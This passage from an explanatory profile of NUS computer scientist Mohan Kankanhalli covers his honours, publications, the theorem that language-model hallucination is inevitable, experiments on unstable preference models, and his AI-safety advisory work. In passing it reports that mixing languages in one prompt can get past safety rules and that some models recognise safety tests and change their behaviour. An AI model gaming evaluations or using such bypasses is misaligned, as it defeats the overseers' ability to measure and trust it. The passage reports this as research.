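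That comparison favours the watermark, because passive detectors have to judge images that nobody has marked. The gap was also narrower on a second set of faces, where one face-swapping method left 91% of the digits intact and harmless resizing left 97%. Adoption is the larger obstacle, because the method can't help with a photo that nobody marked before the forgery, and a missing mark doesn't show that a picture is fake. The method suits a news agency or a camera maker better than someone who finds a suspicious video online.

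### Fellowships, medals and prizes

Kankanhalli gives these honours and reasons in his CV:

| Year | Honour | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Lifetime Achievement Award, Kannada Association Singapore | Achievements among Singapore's community from Karnataka, in India |
| 2014 | Fellow, Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) | Multimedia content processing and security |
| 2015 | Public Administration Medal (Bronze), Singapore | Graduate education |
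| 2021 | Public Administration Medal (Silver), Singapore | Computing education |
| 2022 | Fellow, Singapore National Academy of Science | Multimedia content processing and security; computing education and research in Singapore |
| 2022 | Fellow, Asia-Pacific Artificial Intelligence Association | None given |
| 2024 | Fellow, International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) | Multimedia content processing and security |
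| 2024 | Fellow, Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Multimedia content processing and security |

The ACM announced its 2024 fellows in January 2025, so either year may appear.

The IEEE and ACM fellowships carry the most weight in computer science. Candidates for both need a nomination and written support from other members. At the IEEE, specialists in the candidate's field assess the case, a general committee ranks it against others, and the board decides. The IEEE can elect at most 0.1% of its voting members each year. At the ACM, a committee chooses the fellows, who make up about 1% of members.

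Election is good evidence that senior people in the field consider a body of work important. The committees don't rerun experiments, so election is weak evidence that any particular result is right. It also depends on the researcher being known. Kankanhalli was director of conferences for the ACM's multimedia group from 2009 to 2013 and has edited several journals, which must have helped people notice his work.

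The IEEE elected him a fellow before the papers on unlearning and deepfakes, so that honour must have been for his earlier research. The nearly identical wording of the later citations suggests that nominators reused a successful description. Separate committees still had to agree with it, but the four fellowships are probably not four independent judgements of his work.

He won teaching awards from the School of Computing in 1999 and 2000 and from the university in 2003 and 2004. His paper awards are mostly for work outside the main line of his security research:

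- Two best paper awards in 2009, for work on what motivates people to contribute to social media and on watermarking sets of numbers.
- Best student paper at the ACM's main multimedia conference in 2019, for the work on misleading machines.
- A prize for new ideas at the same conference in 2022, for generating stories from video.
- An ACM health-computing journal's best paper award for 2024, for a study of why people agree to use health apps. NUS Computing reported it in January 2026.

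In 2024 his group also won a workshop contest to fool AI models that read both images and text. He received awards for journal editing in 2010 and 2013, and one for reviewing in 2010.

### Papers and students

Kankanhalli reports more than 290 conference papers and 190 journal papers, with over 30,000 citations on Google Scholar. His full list has 297 conference entries and 191 journal entries, but at least six journal papers appear twice, so the journal total is closer to 185. That makes about 480 papers in 38 years, most of them written while he also held administrative posts. He seems to have written only one alone, a 1993 paper on digital curves. Students and postdocs are first authors on many of the others, so the citation count reflects their work as well as his.

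By his own list, he has supervised 52 master's students, 36 PhD students and 20 postdocs, including those still working with him. Of these, 50 master's students and 32 PhD students have finished, and 17 postdocs have moved on, most of them to university posts. His first PhD student, Sabu Emmanuel, wrote about digital rights for broadcast video in 2002. The most recent to finish, Yash Sinha, wrote about machine unlearning in 2025.

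## What has he found and said about the limits and risks of AI?

In January 2024, Kankanhalli and his NUS colleagues Ziwei Xu and Sanjay Jain published a proof that language models can never be completely free of hallucinations, meaning false output presented as true. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a method from the mathematical theory of learning, on which Jain had co-written a textbook. Xu, the first author, is a former student of Kankanhalli's.

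### The hallucination theorem

Truth is hard to define for sentences about the real world, so Xu and colleagues work in a simplified one, where a function f gives the only correct answer to each question. The function is computable, meaning that some program could work out each answer in a finite time. A language model is also a computable function from questions to answers. Training takes it through a series of states, one before it has seen any examples and one after each example. The model hallucinates with respect to f if it gets at least one question wrong in every one of these states.

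This is a very strict standard, because a single wrong answer among infinitely many is enough to fail a state.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor used around 1890 to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Number all the models and all the possible questions. Then invent a truth function by making the correct answer to question i something that none of the first i models says. In this made-up example, the answers are whole numbers, and the truth is the smallest number from 1 upwards that the rule allows:

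| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Truth | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Model 1 gets every question wrong. Model 2 gets only question 1 right, and model 3 gets only questions 1 and 2 right. If the table goes on forever, each model is wrong on infinitely many questions, because it fails every question from its own number onwards. The truth function is still computable, because a program can answer question i by running the first i models and giving an answer that differs from all of theirs.

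The list may contain infinitely many models, provided a program can generate it. One such list includes every model that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Xu and colleagues say that this covers all existing language models. For any other computable model, they list only that model's training states, so the truth function on which it fails is specific to that model.

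So no computable model can learn every computable function, whatever its size, design or training data. E. Mark Gold proved a similar result in 1967. The theorem doesn't show that a model must be wrong about any particular subject. A simple program can add whole numbers correctly every time, and the theorem implies only that it will get some other function wrong.

The theorem also gives no error rate for ordinary questions, since it relies on a truth function built to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues extend the argument to orderings, such as rankings of films. Suppose a model has seen how a critic ranks 100 films and must predict which of two new ones she prefers. Either order fits the data, so whichever the model picks could be wrong, and the same is true of the next two films. The mistake would come from having no information about the new films rather than from bad reasoning, so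 the sensible answer would be "I don't know".

Some of their other examples are problems that take too long to solve. One is to list every string of n letters using only two letters. There are 8 strings of length 3 but more than a billion of length 30, so a polynomial-time model can't list them all once n is large enough. This is a real limit, though most people would call the result an unfinished answer rather than a hallucination.

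### Replies to the theorem

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept that hallucinations are inevitable but deny that this explains the problems people have with real models. Suzuki's slides, *Hallucinations are statistically negligible*, describe the theorem as a worst-case result. His example of an everyday hallucination, which the diagonal argument does not predict, is a chatbot's answer that Hong Kong's HKU station has four lifts to exit A1.

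A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in use. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question from the 21st onwards would make about one mistake in a million answers. Xu and colleagues don't really dispute this, and they concede that their approach gives little insight into probabilities and doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's abilities.

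In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala give a statistical argument that does concern error rates. A model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements are true. They show that a calibrated model must hallucinate some arbitrary facts at a minimum rate, even when the training data contain no errors. Arbitrary facts are those that nobody could work out from the training data. This result explains much better than diagonalisation does why a model might invent an obscure person's birthday.

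Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and two colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it is unsure.

Whether a model can avoid the theorem's conclusion by abstaining depends on what counts as a hallucination. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, "I don't know" is an error because it differs from the correct answer. In their discussion, however, they say that a model that never answers never hallucinates, which is closer to ordinary usage. They also say that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some formal world. That is true, but users care about the actual world, where a model that answers only what it can check might never be wrong.

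Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't apply to a model that gets extra information about the truth from an outside source, such as a database. In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues likewise prove that hallucinations are inevitable, but they propose two ways around this, one of which involves retrieval. A calculator helps less in theory, because a model with a calculator is still a single computable program, so the diagonal argument still applies.

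Xu and colleagues also conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails, a knowledge base and human control. They call this a direct corollary, which overstates the case. No program can compute every computable function, yet engineers safely use programs for narrow, critical jobs after testing them. The mistakes that models make in practice are a better reason for caution. For example, the paper cites a chatbot whose bad advice left an airline liable to a passenger.

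### Strong preferences and unstable models

A later paper, *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024), is about how AI systems learn what people want. Developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask them to choose one. A preference model learns to predict these choices, and developers use it to train a chatbot to give answers people like. Xu and Kankanhalli asked how far a small change in one preference can shift the model's prediction of another. The paper appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

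They concentrate on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard preference model that gives each option i a score sᵢ. The probability that people prefer i to j is

p(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)).

The odds, p/(1 − p), are then e^(sᵢ − sⱼ). The gap between i and j is the gap between i and k plus the gap between k and j, so the odds multiply:

odds(i over j) = odds(i over k) × odds(k over j).

People's preferences between i and k and between k and j therefore determine the model's prediction for i and j, even if nobody has compared i with j. If people prefer i to k with probability 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1. If they prefer k to j with probability 0.02, the odds are 1 to 49. Multiplying these odds gives 99/49, or about 2 to 1, so the model predicts that people prefer i to j with probability 0.67. If the first probability is 0.98 instead of 0.99, its odds fall to 49 to 1, the product is exactly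 1, and the prediction drops to 0.50.

A one-percentage-point change has moved the prediction by 17 points. If people were evenly split between k and j, the same change would move it by only one point.

(Xu and Kankanhalli's own example compares 0.9999 with 0.9801. Their formula gives predictions of 0.995 and 0.50, but they print the first as 0.96 in one place and 0.95 in another, which understates their case.)

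Part of the effect comes from measuring preferences as probabilities. A small drop from 0.99 to 0.98 roughly halves the odds, and the odds of i over j halve as well. This is still a real problem because developers can't measure such extreme probabilities precisely. In 100 comparisons, the difference between 0.99 and 0.98 is one person's choice, which can decide whether the model favours i over j or treats them as equal.

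Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the same problem affects a broad class of models that compare options in pairs by their scores. Asking people to rank three or more options should reduce it, but this data costs more to collect. Developers can also weaken strong preferences in the data, which makes the model more stable but less faithful to what people said. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest accepting the instability in a model that only suppresses unsafe behaviour in a limited area, and weakening the preferences in a general-purpose model.

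### Testing the prediction

Xu and Kankanhalli checked whether training passes the problem on from preference models to chatbots. They created datasets of choices between a dog, a cat and a bird. The first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons. The share in which the second beat the third varied across the datasets from 0 to 100%, in steps of 5 percentage points, and no example compared the first with the third. They tried different orders of the animals in case the chatbot was already biased towards one.

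By the formula, raising the second animal's share from 0 to 5% should raise the first animal's chance of beating the third from 0 to 84%. Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, on each dataset three times and asked it for its preference 200 times. Its answers swung from nearly always one animal to nearly always the other after fairly small changes in the data. Zephyr-7B-alpha, another open model, behaved similarly. When the first two animals were evenly matched, Llama's preferences changed more gradually.

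Some of the swings happened outside the range where the theory predicts them. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that biases in the models and difficulties in training may be responsible, but leave the question open. The experiment therefore supports their general warning better than it supports the exact formula.

They also measured how often two existing preference models showed strong preferences, using 8,552 pairs of answers from a public dataset. In 21% of pairs, NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter model assigned a probability of at least 0.99 to the answer people had chosen. In another 14%, it assigned that answer a probability below 0.05, so it strongly favoured the answer people had rejected. The figures for a smaller model from OpenAssistant were 2% and 0.3%, so the risk evidently varies a lot between models.

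In one of the pairs, a user asks about poisoning someone, and the better answer is to ask why the user wants to know. Xu and Kankanhalli added a sentence to that answer expressing reluctance to tell. The NVIDIA model's probability that this answer was better than a long harmful one fell slightly, from 0.9993 to 0.9820. Against a shorter harmful answer, it fell from 0.95 to 0.44, so the model now ranked the harmful answer higher. The example shows that a harmless extra sentence can reverse a ranking, but Xu and Kankanhalli wrote it by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

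### What he has said in public

Kankanhalli's most detailed public comments on AI safety appear in *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World*, an early 2026 article from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The article reports his view that safety is harder when alignment (how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend) varies across formats and languages. A system that handles images and sound as well as text also gives attackers more ways in.

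Kankanhalli told IMDA that "training is not uniform across languages." A person who switches languages within one prompt can therefore sometimes get past a model's safety rules. This matters in Singapore, where many people mix languages in ordinary conversation.

He called the lack of data "the most important challenge" in testing for such failures, because test sets that simulate attacks or cover different cultures take a long time to make. For example, testing four languages and every mixture of two of them would require ten sets of prompts. Testing them all in text, images and speech would require thirty, without accounting for cultural differences.

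Kankanhalli also praised the close contact between researchers, the regulator and industry in Singapore. He credited IMDA with giving researchers real problems to work on and ensuring long-term funding for local safety research. He is well placed to judge this, but his assessment is not independent, because he was speaking in IMDA's own article and helps lead AI Singapore, which IMDA backs.

In his undated message as director of the NUS AI Institute, Kankanhalli writes mostly about the benefits of AI and doesn't name any particular risk.

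In February 2024, he and Anthony Tung, another professor at the School of Computing, warned people against sharing too much on social media, according to a summary published alongside NUS Computing's *Mistakes, false stories*. The warning fits his earlier privacy research, which showed how separate clues can combine to identify a person.

### Advisory roles and the Singapore Consensus

Kankanhalli lists three advisory posts on AI and technology policy outside Singapore's own institutions:

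- Member of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on AI, January 2023 to December 2024.
- Member of the ACM's Global Technology Policy Council since April 2025.
- Member of the Global AI Advisory Council at EY, the accounting and consulting firm, since October 2025.

The Singapore Conference on AI's April 2025 biography of him still describes him as a member of the World Economic Forum council, but it may reuse an older text. His CV is the better source for the dates.

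That conference brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries on 26 April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents the result and lists Kankanhalli among the individual contributors. An eight-member committee, which didn't include him, prepared the first draft, and the participants then commented on it. The document divides AI safety research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. It includes a disclaimer that contributors' views don't necessarily reflect those of their employers.

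He had a more senior role in the second edition, as one of 14 members of its steering committee. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) was published in July after a meeting in May. Its warnings are much starker than anything in his own public comments. It says that a major biological attack using AI may be possible within months or years. It also says that some models can now recognise safety tests and change their behaviour, which makes the results less reliable, and it treats this as an early warning that people could lose control of AI systems.

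The 2026 document calls for research on tests that still work when a model can recognise them, and on ways to verify AI systems that supervise other AI systems. It adds that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them and are accountable for doing so.

Kankanhalli's place on the committee is good evidence that he takes these subjects seriously, but weaker evidence of his view on any one of them, because three other people led the writing and the text is meant to record broad agreement among more than 100 contributors.

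Kankanhalli doesn't appear to have published a statement in his own name on catastrophic risk or on pausing AI development, although he may have discussed either in a hard-to-find talk or interview. When Anthropic called for a worldwide pause in frontier AI development in June 2026, his colleague Jungpil Hahn responded in NUS News' *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (2026). Hahn shared the concern but thought a pause would be difficult to enforce.

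Kankanhalli's clearest statement on regulation is in the hallucination paper, where he, Xu and Jain call for "appropriate regulations" to stop people using language models beyond the limits of their abilities. They don't say what the rules should require or who should enforce them.
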